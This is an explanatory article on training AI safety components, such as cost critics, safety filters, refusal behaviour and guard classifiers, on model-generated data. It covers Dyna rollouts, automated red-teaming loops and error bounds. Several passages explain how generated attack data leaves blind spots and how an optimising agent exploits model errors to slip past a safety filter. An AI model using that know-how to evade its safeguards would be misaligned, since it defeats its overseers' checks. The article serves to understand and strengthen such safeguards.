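# Training safety components on data that a model generates about itself

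## What it means to train a safety component on generated data

A safety component is any trained part of an AI system that is meant to prevent harm. In a delivery robot, it may be a small network that blocks a step towards a staircase. In a chatbot, it may be the learned habit of declining to explain how to make a nerve agent. The training examples that matter most show the harm, such as a fall, a collision or a dangerous answer. Developers have few of these, and it would be wrong to wait for accidents to collect more, so many developers use a model to generate them. The robot practises in a learned simulation of its surroundings, and the chatbot trains on attacks and answers written by a language model.

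A safety component trained on generated data depends on the model that generated the data. A blind spot is a class of dangerous cases that the component misses because they are absent from the generated data or labeled as safe in it.

Five components come up again and again, and they differ in what they take in and put out.

| Component | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost critic | A state of the environment, usually with a proposed action | A number: how much harm will follow |
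| Safety filter | The current state and the action that the agent proposes | The same action, or a fallback such as braking if the filter predicts failure |
| Refusal behaviour | A user's request and the conversation so far | A refusal in place of an answer |
| Guard classifier | Text or images on their way into or out of another model | A label: permitted or forbidden |
| Probe | A model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute as it works | A score for some property, such as harmful intent |

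The critic takes its name from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic as a learned approximation of the value function, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards. A cost critic predicts harm instead of reward in the same way. Some safety filters contain a cost critic and intervene when its estimate crosses a threshold. Refusal behaviour is harder to isolate because it depends on the same weights that produce the chatbot's ordinary answers. Any of these components can let harm through or raise a false alarm. In a chatbot, a false alarm is called over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests.

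### The Dyna loop

Robots and game-playing agents get their generated data from a world model, a learned model that predicts what happens next, given a situation and an action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, says this prediction can include the next state, the next observation, the reward and a separate safety cost. Feeding each predicted state back into the model with another action produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of states generated without contact with the real environment.

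Dyna is the classic scheme for learning from such rollouts. The agent learns both from real experience and from experience generated by its learned model of the world. *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presented this as a single process that operates alternately on the world and on the model.

Suppose a robot lives on a grid of square cells. It starts on the left, its goal is on the right, and a pit lies on the straight line between them. Entering the pit costs 1 and ends the run; every other step costs nothing. So far the robot has always gone around, so it has never entered the pit. With a cost critic added, the Dyna loop runs like this:

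1. Act. The robot chooses an action by its current policy, the rule that maps states to actions, and carries it out.
2. Record. It stores the state, the action, the cost and the state that followed.
3. Fit the model. It adjusts the world model until the predictions match the record, for example by shrinking the squared distance between predicted and actual next states.
4. Generate rollouts. It starts from a state in the record and lets the model predict the results of one or more further actions.
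5. Update. It applies the learning rule to the real steps and the imagined steps alike, and so changes both the policy and the cost critic.

*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, describes the agent in step 5 as learning from simulated experiences "just as if they had really happened". The basic update does not give simulated steps less weight than real ones.

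How the loop handles the pit depends on the kind of world model. In Dyna-Q, the simplest version, the model is a table of past transitions, and step 4 draws only on state-action pairs the agent has already tried. The step into the pit is not in the table, so no rollout contains it. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that with a deterministic table, imagining a single step amounts to replaying a stored transition.

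A neural network does make up outcomes for cells the agent has never visited, because it returns a prediction for every cell. Since all the cells around the pit are ordinary floor, it will probably predict ordinary floor there too. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* reports an intermediate case. In its Dyna-Q experiments, the agent could simulate actions it had never tried, and the initial model assumed that they earned nothing and left the state unchanged. Under that assumption, the model would predict the same result for stepping into the pit as for bumping into a wall.

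### The language-model loop

Language models can be trained in a loop that uses red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. People can write the attacks by hand, but in the generated version a model called the attacker writes them, and the model being trained is called the defender.

1. Generate attacks. The developer gives the attacker a list of forbidden topics, perhaps with some sample attacks, and the attacker writes thousands of requests meant to draw out forbidden answers.
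2. Generate answers. The defender, or a model closely related to it, responds to each request.
3. Label. A grader marks each answer as acceptable or harmful. The grader is often another language model with a written policy to apply, and people may check a sample.
4. Fine-tune. The developer trains the defender further, so that refusals become more likely where the answer was harmful. Harmless requests with helpful answers usually go into the mix as well, to hold down over-refusal.

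The developer can then repeat the loop against the new defender. When the attacker and defender learn against each other, the training is called self-play. Sometimes one model plays both roles. Developers usually measure progress by the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the forbidden behaviour.

The same material can train the other text safeguards. A guard classifier learns directly from the labelled requests and answers. For a probe, the developer runs the texts through a model, saves the activations and trains a small classifier to predict the labels from those activations.

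### Data about itself

In both loops, the data is about the system that learns from it, though in different ways. In the Dyna case, as Murphy describes it, each rollout starts from a state the agent has visited and follows the agent's current policy inside the learned model. The stored real experience may include episodes from many older policies, but the imagined episodes come from the current policy. The generated data therefore contains many examples of states the agent already tends to reach and few examples of other states.

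This is sensible for learning to reach a goal, because there is little point in practising on cells the robot will never cross. But a safety component matters most when something unusual has happened, such as a person pushing the robot, a wheel slipping, or someone moving the goal. The robot is then out-of-distribution, in a situation unlike the data its models trained on, and its cost critic has trained on few or no rollouts from there.

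In the language-model loop, the defender's answers are its own behaviour, and the attacks come from the same model or a related one. Models that share training data are likely to share gaps. An attacker trained on little text in a certain dialect will rarely write attacks in it, and one that has learned to refuse may not write the worst attacks. Wang and colleagues argue that when a world model is used to evaluate an agent, the result is useful only if the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the agent. For the same reason, a grader from the defender's model family is a weak check.

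### Three faults

A wrong prediction, a wrong label and a case never generated can all end with the robot in the pit. They act on the safety component in different ways, though, and they need different repairs. The arithmetic of a cost critic shows how. Each time the critic meets a step, real or imagined, it moves its estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [c + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

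Here Q(s, a) is the harm the critic predicts after action a in state s, c is the harm from the step itself, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, γ discounts later harm, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate toward its target. Suppose α is 0.5, the critic's initial estimate for the step into the pit is 0.4, and a safety filter blocks any step with an estimate above 0.2. If the rollouts showed the fall and its harm correctly, the target would be 1, and ten updates would raise the estimate to 0.999, so the filter would keep blocking the step.

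Now suppose the world model predicts ordinary floor where the pit is. The imagined robot crosses the pit and reaches the goal at zero cost, so the target is 0 once the critic has learned that the floor beyond the pit also has zero cost. Two updates lower the critic's estimate to 0.1, which is below the filter's threshold, and ten lower it to 0.0004. The rollouts have trained away the critic's initially cautious estimate. Generating more rollouts makes this worse because each one repeats the same false prediction. Fixing the problem requires either real data about the pit to correct the world model or a way to mark its prediction as untrustworthy.

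A wrong label produces the same numbers for a different reason. Suppose the world model does predict the fall, but the engineer wrote a cost function that counts only collisions with walls. The imagined robot falls into the pit, the run ends with a recorded cost of 0, and the estimate drops to 0.0004 as before. This time the fall is visible in the rollouts, so correcting the cost function and relabelling the old rollouts will fix the critic without any new steps in the real world.

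If no rollout includes the step into the pit, a critic that stores its estimates in a table, as in the table version of Dyna-Q, never updates its estimate for that step, which stays at 0.4. The filter blocks the step only because the critic happened to start at that value. If it had started at 0, the filter would have let the robot fall. A neural critic doesn't even keep its starting value, because updates for the neighbouring cells, which are all safe, change weights that the pit's estimate also depends on. Better labels can't fix this, because the data lacks coverage, which is how much of the range of possible situations it contains. Someone has to make the generator produce the missing case.

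Wang and colleagues' survey similarly distinguishes missing experience, errors in predicted dynamics, and hazards that the cost function omits. It assigns each failure to the earliest stage at which something relevant to safety went wrong. By that rule, the false floor is a coverage failure, because the real record already lacked the step into the pit when the model mispredicted it. The rule suits an investigation of the whole system, but the nearer cause also matters for the safety component, because a false rollout makes it less cautious while a missing one may not.

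The same faults occur with language models, though wrong predictions are rarer. The generated data might lack attacks spread over ten innocent-looking messages because the attacker only ever writes one. The grader might wrongly pass a dangerous chemistry answer because it can't assess the chemistry. Wrong predictions are rarer because an answer the defender wrote is a sample of its actual behaviour rather than a forecast. They still occur wherever a model stands in for something else, whether it simulates a user, invents a software tool's output, or answers in place of a related model that is the defender.

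Two further mechanisms make the harm from wrong predictions disproportionate to their number. The first is compounding error, in which small prediction errors grow as each generated step or training round builds on the last. Once a rollout has placed the robot on floor that isn't there, every later step starts from an impossible position. Murphy lists short rollouts from visited states as a common defence. The second is model exploitation, in which an optimised policy tends to choose actions whose results the model wrongly predicts to be good. The pit lies on the shortest route to the goal, so a policy seeking short routes will head for the cell where the model is wrong. Gammelli and colleagues warn that such exploitation can lead to catastrophic failures.

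Ensemble disagreement, the spread among the predictions of several separately trained models, is a popular warning sign for both. If five models make different predictions about the cell, the critic can treat it as dangerous. But five models trained only on floor may well all predict floor. Wang and colleagues also cite work on learning from fixed datasets in which unreliable explicit uncertainty estimates hurt performance.

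An ordinary reinforcement learning agent corrects an over-optimistic model by acting on the error and observing the result. Sutton tested this by blocking a short path through a maze after 1,000 steps. The Dyna-Q agents, whose models still contained the old path, reliably found the other route after about 800 more steps. If the model misses a hazard such as a pit, however, the agent discovers it by falling in. Overly cautious errors last longer. When Sutton opened a shortcut in another maze, only the agent with a built-in bonus for retrying neglected actions discovered it. A safety filter that raises a false alarm has the same problem, because it blocks the step that would show the alarm was false.

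### Why developers accept these risks

The most obvious reason to train a safety component on generated data is that real experience is slow and sometimes dangerous to collect. DQN, a well-known game-playing system, needed 200 million samples to learn its games without a model (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2024). A physical robot cannot practise on that scale, and the problem is worse for a safety component because the samples it needs most are the ones in which something breaks or someone gets hurt. Some failures are also so rare that years of normal operation might contain none.

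When the model is good, learning from imagined experience greatly reduces how much real experience an agent needs. The chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* reports that in a maze of 47 cells, agents that learned from real steps alone needed about 25 trips to come close to the best route. With five imagined steps for each real one they needed about five trips, and with fifty they needed three. If every trip risks a fall, this greatly reduces the risk. However, the maze was a favorable test because it had no hazards and the model never held incorrect information. Sutton's 1991 overview, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, describes learned world models as "ofttimes incorrect" and presents planning with them as part of the design.

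For language models, attacks written by people are scarce. Professional attack writers are slow and expensive, and the work can be unpleasant. A system that has no users yet has no logs of real abuse, and serious attackers don't share their methods. A model can write thousands of attacks overnight. Developers often have to choose between generated attacks and hardly any, which is a decent reason to use generated ones but doesn't mean they cover what people will try.

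### What different kinds of evidence can show

Wang and colleagues sort evidence about safety into four levels by how far along the path to harm it reaches. Model-level evidence concerns predictions, such as whether the world model's predictions include a pit in the robot's path. Planning-level evidence concerns how those predictions are used, such as whether the planner ranks the route across the pit above a detour. Behaviour-level evidence comes from execution and shows whether the robot actually falls. Operational evidence concerns sustained use, including how soon staff notice a failure, whether the robot recovers, and whether existing protections still work after an update.

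Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A model can predict thousands of cells almost perfectly and still get the pit wrong. The survey calls an error decision-critical if it changes a choice relevant to safety, such as which plan looks safest. A missing pit is such an error, but a wrong floor colour usually isn't. Success at a later level doesn't imply success at the earlier ones either. A robot may never fall because of a cautious motor controller rather than its cost critic, so the survey records separately whether a study isolated the learned model as the cause. In one of its examples, an experiment with a real quadcopter, a world model's prediction errors revealed unexpected forces. This is operational evidence about detection, but it doesn't show whether the aircraft could have recovered in time.

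The methods used to study generated training data cover different amounts of this path. A mathematical proof can bound the damage from a model's errors in every case that meets its assumptions, but it can't show that a particular robot or chatbot meets them. In a simulator, the experimenter knows where every pit is and can count the ones the critic missed. Simulators are therefore the best place to tell the three faults apart, though their worlds are much simpler than the real one.

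Tests on robots include the effects of friction, delay and worn parts, but usually have few trials. A hundred runs without a fall are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fall rate of about 3%. Experiments on language models can use many thousands of attacks, but an attack success rate measures only how the safeguard handles the attacks in the test. If the same attacker produced the training data and the test, both will lack the attacks it missed. A model that grades the results may also repeat the mistakes of the model that labelled the training data, and so mark the safeguard's errors as correct. Only production systems meet real users and real attackers. Their operators can count what a safeguard stopped, but they mostly learn what it let through when someone reports it or goes back through the logs.

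## What the mathematics says about errors in generated data

A small error in generated data can become a large error in a safety component. The error can grow during a rollout, because each imagined step starts from the previous one, or when an agent picks the action that its model rates best. Repeated training adds to the error, because the model learns from data that an earlier version of itself produced. Researchers have proved theorems about each of these effects, mostly for systems much simpler than a robot or a chatbot.

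### Growth within a rollout

The simulation lemma bounds the difference between a policy's return in a learned model and its return in the real environment. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) proves it for environments with a finite number of states. In the paper, a model is accurate to within α if every expected reward and transition probability in it is within α of the true value. If α is small enough, on the order of (ε/(NTG))², the discounted return of every policy from every starting state in the model is within ε of its true value. Here N is the number of states, T is the number of steps before discounting makes later rewards negligible, and G is the largest return possible in T steps. The proof also works for costs, so the lemma applies to a cost critic that has learned its world model's costs perfectly.

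Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a more convenient form, for rewards between 0 and 1:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

V(s) is the true discounted total reward from state s under some policy, V̂(s) is the same total in the learned model, and γ is the discount. ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward of a single step. ε_T is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, summed over all next states, so a model that moves 1% of the probability to the wrong next states has an ε_T of 0.02. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that contribute substantially to the total. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

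The effect of reward errors grows in proportion to the horizon, and the effect of transition errors grows with its square. A wrong reward changes one entry in the sum, while a wrong transition puts the agent in the wrong state and can change every entry after it. If the model misplaces 1% of the transition probability at every step, the bound allows an error of 0.9 out of a possible 10 when the discount factor is 0.9. When the discount factor is 0.99, the bound allows an error of 99 out of a possible 100, so it guarantees almost nothing.

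The usual bound is loose partly because its proof counts another 1% of the probability as misplaced at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the probability still lies where the real environment puts it, which is at least 0.99^t after t steps. Their bound on the error in predicted total reward falls to 0.83 out of a possible 10 at a discount of 0.9, and to about 50 out of 100 at 0.99. They also prove that no smaller bound is possible, using an environment with two states that the agent can never leave. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives nothing, but the model adds a 1% chance per step of moving from the first to the second. If the reward is replaced with harm, the example describes a robot stuck in a harmful state and a world model that wrongly gives it a small chance of escape. At a discount of 0.99, a critic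 trained on that model would predict about half the true harm.

ε_T is difficult to use for a safety component because it is the largest error anywhere. In the grid world with the pit, suppose the model is right about every cell except one, where it assigns all the probability to floor but the true outcome is a fall. Then ε_T takes its maximum value of 2, and at a discount of 0.9 even the tight bound allows an error of 9 out of 10. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version of the bound that uses the model's average error on the recorded data, which a developer can estimate. This version needs an extra term for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. That term is large for behaviour missing from the data, such as a first step into the pit.

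Kearns and Singh's algorithm avoids the problem by using its model only at "known" states, where it has tried every action many times. In the model, every transition to an unknown state leads instead to one extra state with zero reward and no exit. Because rewards in their setting are never negative, this can make a policy look worse than it is, but it can't make one look better by more than a small error ε. A cost critic could use the same construction by giving the extra state the highest possible cost. The method needs a lot of data, because the number of visits required to make a state known grows with the fourth power of NTG/ε. Doubling the number of states, N, therefore multiplies the required visits by at least 16. The algorithm's guarantee also depends on deliberately visiting unknown states when it can't do well without them, and for a robot beside a pit, such a visit may mean falling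 in.

Comparing probabilities state by state suits a grid. A real robot's world model usually predicts positions and speeds, where being wrong by a millimetre differs from being wrong by a metre. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a bound of this kind for deterministic environments:

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γ L_r (1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π))]

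J is the policy's discounted return in the real environment and Ĵ is its return in the learned model. ε_rew is the largest error in the predicted reward for one step, and ε_dyn is the largest distance between a predicted next state and the true one. If two situations differ by a distance d, counting both state and action, the next states differ by at most L_f × d and the rewards by at most L_r × d. If two states differ by d, the policy's actions differ by at most L_π × d. The bound holds only if γ L_f (1 + L_π) is below 1.

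The proof follows the gap between the imagined state and the real one. Each step multiplies the existing gap by at most L_f (1 + L_π), because the policy also reacts to the wrong state, and then adds a fresh error of at most ε_dyn. With a discount of 0.9, a reward constant L_r of 1 and a policy constant L_π of 0.2, a small change in the dynamics constant has a large effect:

| | L_f = 0.8 | L_f = 0.9 |
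|---|---|---|
| Largest growth of an existing gap in one step | × 0.96 | × 1.08 |
| Largest gap after 10 steps | 8.4 × ε_dyn | 14.5 × ε_dyn |
| Largest gap after 50 steps | 21.8 × ε_dyn | 574 × ε_dyn |
| Multiplier on dynamics error in the bound | 79 | 386 |
| Multiplier on reward error in the bound | 10 | 10 |

In the left column, old errors fade and the gap never exceeds 25 × ε_dyn. In the right column, errors grow, and only discounting keeps the total finite. If the dynamics constant is above about 0.926, the condition fails and the bound no longer holds. Tests of world models show both patterns. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), the MoSim model's error started low and grew exponentially with rollout length, while the errors of three other models changed less. On a task with a spinning object, the error fell, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

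Harm often begins abruptly, so bounds that depend on smoothness suit it poorly. Suppose the cost rises from 0 to 1 within a centimetre of the pit's edge and distances are in metres. Then L_r is at least 100, and the multiplier of 79 becomes about 7,900. L_f is probably too large for the condition as well, because the motion also changes suddenly at the edge, where a robot on one side rolls on and a robot on the other falls. Timor and colleagues' proof uses the real environment's L_f and L_r. The argument would also work with the learned model's constants, but making that model smoother doesn't help much, because a smooth model of an abrupt edge has a large ε_dyn.

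The experimenters checked the inequality on 525 configurations, made up of 150 synthetic environments and 375 versions of a standard control problem with linear motion and a quadratic reward. The bound held in every one, as expected if the theorem is correct, but it was often loose. At the median, it was about 65 times larger than the actual gap, though in the tightest configuration the two were almost equal. A developer therefore can't treat the bound as a forecast of the gap, and dividing it by 65 could give an underestimate. The tests also used deterministic environments, constants available from formulas, and faulty models made by perturbing correct ones, none of which applies to a neural world model of a busy street.

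A separate experiment in the same work suggests that the dynamics error, which has the larger multiplier, is also harder to reduce. In an artificial control environment, the squared error of the learned reward was inversely proportional to the number of samples raised to the power 0.96. For the learned dynamics, the power was 0.11. At those rates, halving the squared error takes about twice as much data for the reward and more than 500 times as much for the dynamics. The exact figures depend on the environment and the networks, but a developer who knows the cost function exactly has still removed only the smaller part of the problem.

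### Short rollouts from real states

If errors grow with every imagined step, taking fewer steps should reduce them. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) analyses branched rollouts, which start from a state in the real record and follow the current policy inside the model for k steps. Single-step Dyna is the case k = 1. By starting from many different recorded states, the agent can practise every part of a long task without imagining it from start to finish.

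"When to Trust Your Model" analyzes a trade-off between two sources of error. The recorded states come from an older policy, and ε_π measures the largest difference between that policy and the current one. Longer rollouts reduce the resulting error because they follow the current policy for longer, but every imagined step also adds model error. In the paper's first version of the bound, the added error is always larger than the reduction. With a discount of 0.99, the first imagined step removes about 100 × ε_π from the penalty and adds at least 200 × ε_π. Taken literally, the theorem implies that the model should not be used at all.

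Janner and colleagues traced this to a pessimistic assumption about how fast the model gets worse as the policy changes. They measured it, and found that models trained on more data lost less accuracy under new policies. If ε_m is the model's one-step error under the current policy, the revised penalty is proportional to

γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m / (1 − γ)

By this formula, adding a step to a rollout of length k helps as long as γ^k × ε_π is larger than ε_m. With a discount of 0.99, the best length is 11 steps if the model error is nine tenths of ε_π, 69 steps if it is half of ε_π, and zero if it is above ε_π. So the case for short rollouts depends on how well the model generalises, which has to be measured on the system in question.

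The experiments broadly agreed with the mathematics. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but using single-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained a worse policy, and at 500 steps the predictions were too poor for the policy to learn effectively. With short rollouts, the policies also showed little sign of exploiting the model's errors, and the model tended to underestimate their real returns.

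These tests measured reward. For a cost critic, shorter rollouts give fewer wrong predictions but can miss dangerous states, because a k-step rollout can only reach states within k steps of a recorded one. If the robot has never been within 15 steps of the pit, no 15-step rollout will reach it, however accurate the model is.

More recent work has made longer rollouts usable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses an ensemble of 100 models, while Janner's method usually uses about five. It also adds layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values. This made errors compound less. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) trains robot policies that take in images and instructions. Longer rollouts gave better policies throughout the tested range. The suggested reason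 is that more of them succeeded and so produced a reward to learn from. A fall is a similar yes-or-no signal at the end of a run, so a cost critic may need long rollouts for the same reason.

### Choosing the best-looking action

The bounds so far apply to any policy, including one chosen at random. The problem is worse when an agent searches for good actions, even if its model is not optimistic on average. Suppose the agent has ten equally bad actions, and the model's estimate for each contains an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error because the true values are equal.

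The model overrates the winning action by about 1.54 on average. If Φ(x) is the chance that one error lies below x, the chance that all ten do is Φ(x)¹⁰, and the distribution with this formula has a mean of about 1.54. The model overrates the winner in all but the 1 case in 1,024 where all ten errors are negative. The average rises to 2.5 with 100 actions and 3.2 with 1,000.

The same arithmetic applies to a safety filter. Suppose the filter blocks every action with an estimated harm above 0.2, all the available actions have a true harm of 0.5, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.15. An action chosen at random gets past the filter 2.3% of the time, so a test on random actions would show the filter stopping nearly 98% of harmful actions. But an agent that picks the action with the lowest estimate gets past the filter 21% of the time when it has ten actions to choose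 from, and 90% of the time when it has a hundred.

Real errors are rarely independent. A neural network tends to make similar mistakes about similar actions, so a hundred small variations on one movement give the agent far fewer than a hundred independent chances to find an error. This weakens the effect of selection, but it also means that when the network is wrong, it is wrong about a whole group of similar actions.

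Lobel and Parr show that a policy that is optimal in the learned model can be worse than the truly optimal policy by up to twice the simulation lemma's bound. The bound doubles because the model may overestimate the value of the policy it selects and underestimate the value of the best one. In principle, a second model can correct the overestimate. If its errors are independent of the first model's, its estimate for the selected policy is right on average, because those errors didn't affect which policy was selected. But two models trained on the same record don't have independent errors, and a grader can make the same mistakes as the model it grades.

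Suppose an attacker writes 10,000 requests to generate training data for a language model, and 100 of them draw out a forbidden answer. The developer keeps only the requests that a grader marks as successes. If the grader catches all 100 but also marks 2% of the 9,900 failures as successes, about two thirds of the selected examples (198 of 298) have the wrong label, even though the grader was right about 98% of the requests.

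Timor and colleagues prove that random errors average out under certain conditions. Their theorem concerns REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that runs a batch of K rollouts and uses them to estimate how to change the policy. If every observed reward contains independent noise with mean zero, the estimated change is still right on average. The noise only adds variance, and the bound on this added variance halves when K doubles. But if the rewards contain a systematic bias that depends on what the agent does, the estimate has an error that no number of rollouts can remove.

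Random errors differ from biases in that they change from one sample to the next. A grader that errs at random makes new mistakes each time, so collecting more labels reduces their effect. A world model that wrongly shows floor over the pit does so in every rollout. That error may have arisen by chance during training, but it is fixed afterwards, so it acts as a bias for the agent. The ten errors in the example above are random across actions but fixed for each action, which is why the agent can exploit them.

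A constant bias that doesn't harm a policy can still harm a safety filter. If a grader scores everything 0.1 too low in rollouts of fixed length, the ranking of policies and the direction of learning stay the same. But a filter compares its estimate with a fixed threshold. If it blocks actions with an estimated harm above 0.2 and its estimates are 0.1 too low, it will allow an action with a true harm of 0.25.

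### Growth across training rounds

Developers often run a generation loop more than once, and an attacker may then train on attacks that its predecessor wrote. The simplest model of such a loop is a normal distribution fitted again and again to its own samples. Start with a true mean μ and variance σ², draw n samples, and let m be their average. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from m. Since m is the point that makes this average smallest, the result tends to be too low. Written out:

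Σ(x − m)² = Σ(x − μ)² − n(m − μ)²

The first term on the right has expected value nσ², and the second has expected value σ², because the average of n samples has variance σ²/n. Subtracting the second from the first gives (n − 1)σ², and dividing by n gives an expected variance of σ²(1 − 1/n). If each round draws n new samples from the latest fit and discards the old ones, the expected variance after t rounds is σ²(1 − 1/n)^t. With 100 samples per round, the expected variance halves in 69 rounds.

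Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the shrinkage on average, but the variance still approaches zero in the long run because gains and losses multiply. For example, a quantity that falls by half and then rises by half has lost a quarter of its value. The tails of the distribution shrink most. A value more than three standard deviations above the mean initially has a probability of about 1 in 740, but once the variance has halved, a value that high is about 120 times rarer.

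A kind of attack can disappear from generated data by chance, even if nothing in the process is biased against it. If the kind makes up a share p of what the attacker writes, the chance that it is missing from n samples is (1 − p)^n. With one such attack in 10,000 and 10,000 samples, the chance is 37%. Once the kind is missing from the training set, an attacker that exactly reproduces the proportions in that set can never write it again. If the attacker trains each round only on its own latest 10,000 attacks, the chance that the kind has died out rises to 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten.

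Such decline is called model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues brought it wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024. According to *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), Shumailov's team experimented with mixtures of normal distributions, image generators and language models. They kept the number of samples per round constant and always drew them from the latest model. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that rare events in the original data vanished and the models' behaviour narrowed.

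Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected that developers can keep the original data. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, let each model write a new dataset, and trained the next model from scratch. The error on held-out text rose from round to round when each new dataset replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when it was added to the earlier data. A model of molecule shapes gave a similar result.

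The paper also proves that accumulating data limits the error in linear regression. If new data replaces old, the expected error after n rounds is n times the error after the first. If data accumulates, it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the error after the first, a factor that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the factors are 10 and 1.55. With accumulation, the data from round i makes up only 1/i of the pool, so its noise adds 1/i² to the factor, and these terms have a finite sum.

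The reply is convincing about average error, but one of its experiments is less reassuring about rare cases. In a generator of human faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to produce glasses and accessories. Unusual attacks could disappear from generated data in the same way, and a defender who trains on that data could still see good average results.

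Counting examples by category may not reveal the loss either. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained an image generator on small pictures of clothing for six rounds, mixing fresh real images with partly perturbed generated ones. At the end, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The perturbation had pushed other images into the category and scattered the real bags away from its centre. Similarly, a red team's count of chemical-weapons prompts could stay steady while borderline chemistry questions replace serious attacks.

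Work from 2025 and 2026 gives more exact conditions for avoiding collapse. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) returns to the normal distribution, in a setting where all data accumulates and real samples can't be distinguished from generated ones. If no real data arrives after the start, the average squared error of the fitted mean never falls below its starting value and never exceeds twice that value.

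The loop needs fresh real data to remove the error. Turgeman and Tirer's criterion multiplies the real share of each new batch by the batch's share of all the data so far, and adds up these products over the rounds. The fit converges to the truth if and only if this sum grows without limit. Any constant share of real data is enough. With batches of equal size, even a share that shrinks like 1/ln t is enough, where t is the round number, but one that shrinks like 1/√t is not.

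However, convergence can be extremely slow. As long as generated samples make up less than half of each batch, the error falls at the same rate as with real data alone. When they make up 90%, halving the squared error of the mean takes 32 times as much data, and at 99% it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. This helps explain why other work reaches less hopeful conclusions. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small fixed proportions of real data are not enough, and argues that more human data is needed than earlier studies implied. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, remained stable when 90% of its data in each round was fresh and real. Turgeman and Tirer's own diffusion experiment also differed from their theory in one respect, because quality improved at first and then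 stopped improving when a large share of the images was generated.

Some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for an error that keeps growing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it for an error significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give. A training loop can easily avoid the first kind of collapse and still suffer the second. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone, and *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop further progress. The second definition is the useful one for a safety component, because an error that has stopped growing can still include a lasting blind spot.

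Most of these theorems assume that the developer keeps a random sample of what the model generates, but red-teaming loops usually keep the attacks that worked. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a finding that biased selection can speed up collapse, and notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain regularity conditions. Keeping successful attacks is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it removes the kinds of attack that the current defender already resists. If later training weakens that resistance, the loop may no longer contain the attacks that would reveal the problem.

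### From a theorem to a particular safeguard

A developer who wants to use the simulation lemma as a safety guarantee has to choose between two versions. In the version with a worst-case error, a small bound rules out the blind spot because it covers every starting state, including the one beside the pit. A critic within 0.01 of the truth can't predict a safe step there. But to know the worst-case error, the developer would have to check the model at the pit, which they would only know to do if they had already found the hazard.

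The guarantee that bounds average error is easier to check, but it allows large errors in rare cases. Suppose a robot falls into a pit in one run out of 200, and each fall carries a penalty of 1. A critic that never predicts a fall is wrong by only 0.005 on average. It would satisfy a guarantee of 0.01 and still let the robot fall every time it reached the edge.

Even the worst-case version assumes that the critic has learned the model's costs perfectly. A neural critic adds its own errors, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees for problems too large for a table. The lemma also covers only a discounted sum of costs. Some safety filters instead use a safety value equation that tracks the worst moment on a path, which needs a separate analysis.

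The theorems apply less directly to safeguards for language models, because the collapse results describe the generator, while the safeguard is a different model trained on the generator's output. Keeping the original attacks in the training data preserves only the kinds of attack they include. If a developer starts with 200 attacks written by people, a kind that makes up 1% of real abuse has a 13% chance of being absent from them, and a kind that makes up 0.1% has an 82% chance. Accumulating generated data won't add a missing kind unless the generator produces it independently. A guard classifier may still recognise a kind of attack it never saw in training because it resembles others it did see, but none of these theorems predicts how often that happens.

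## Experiments on agents trained inside a learned world model

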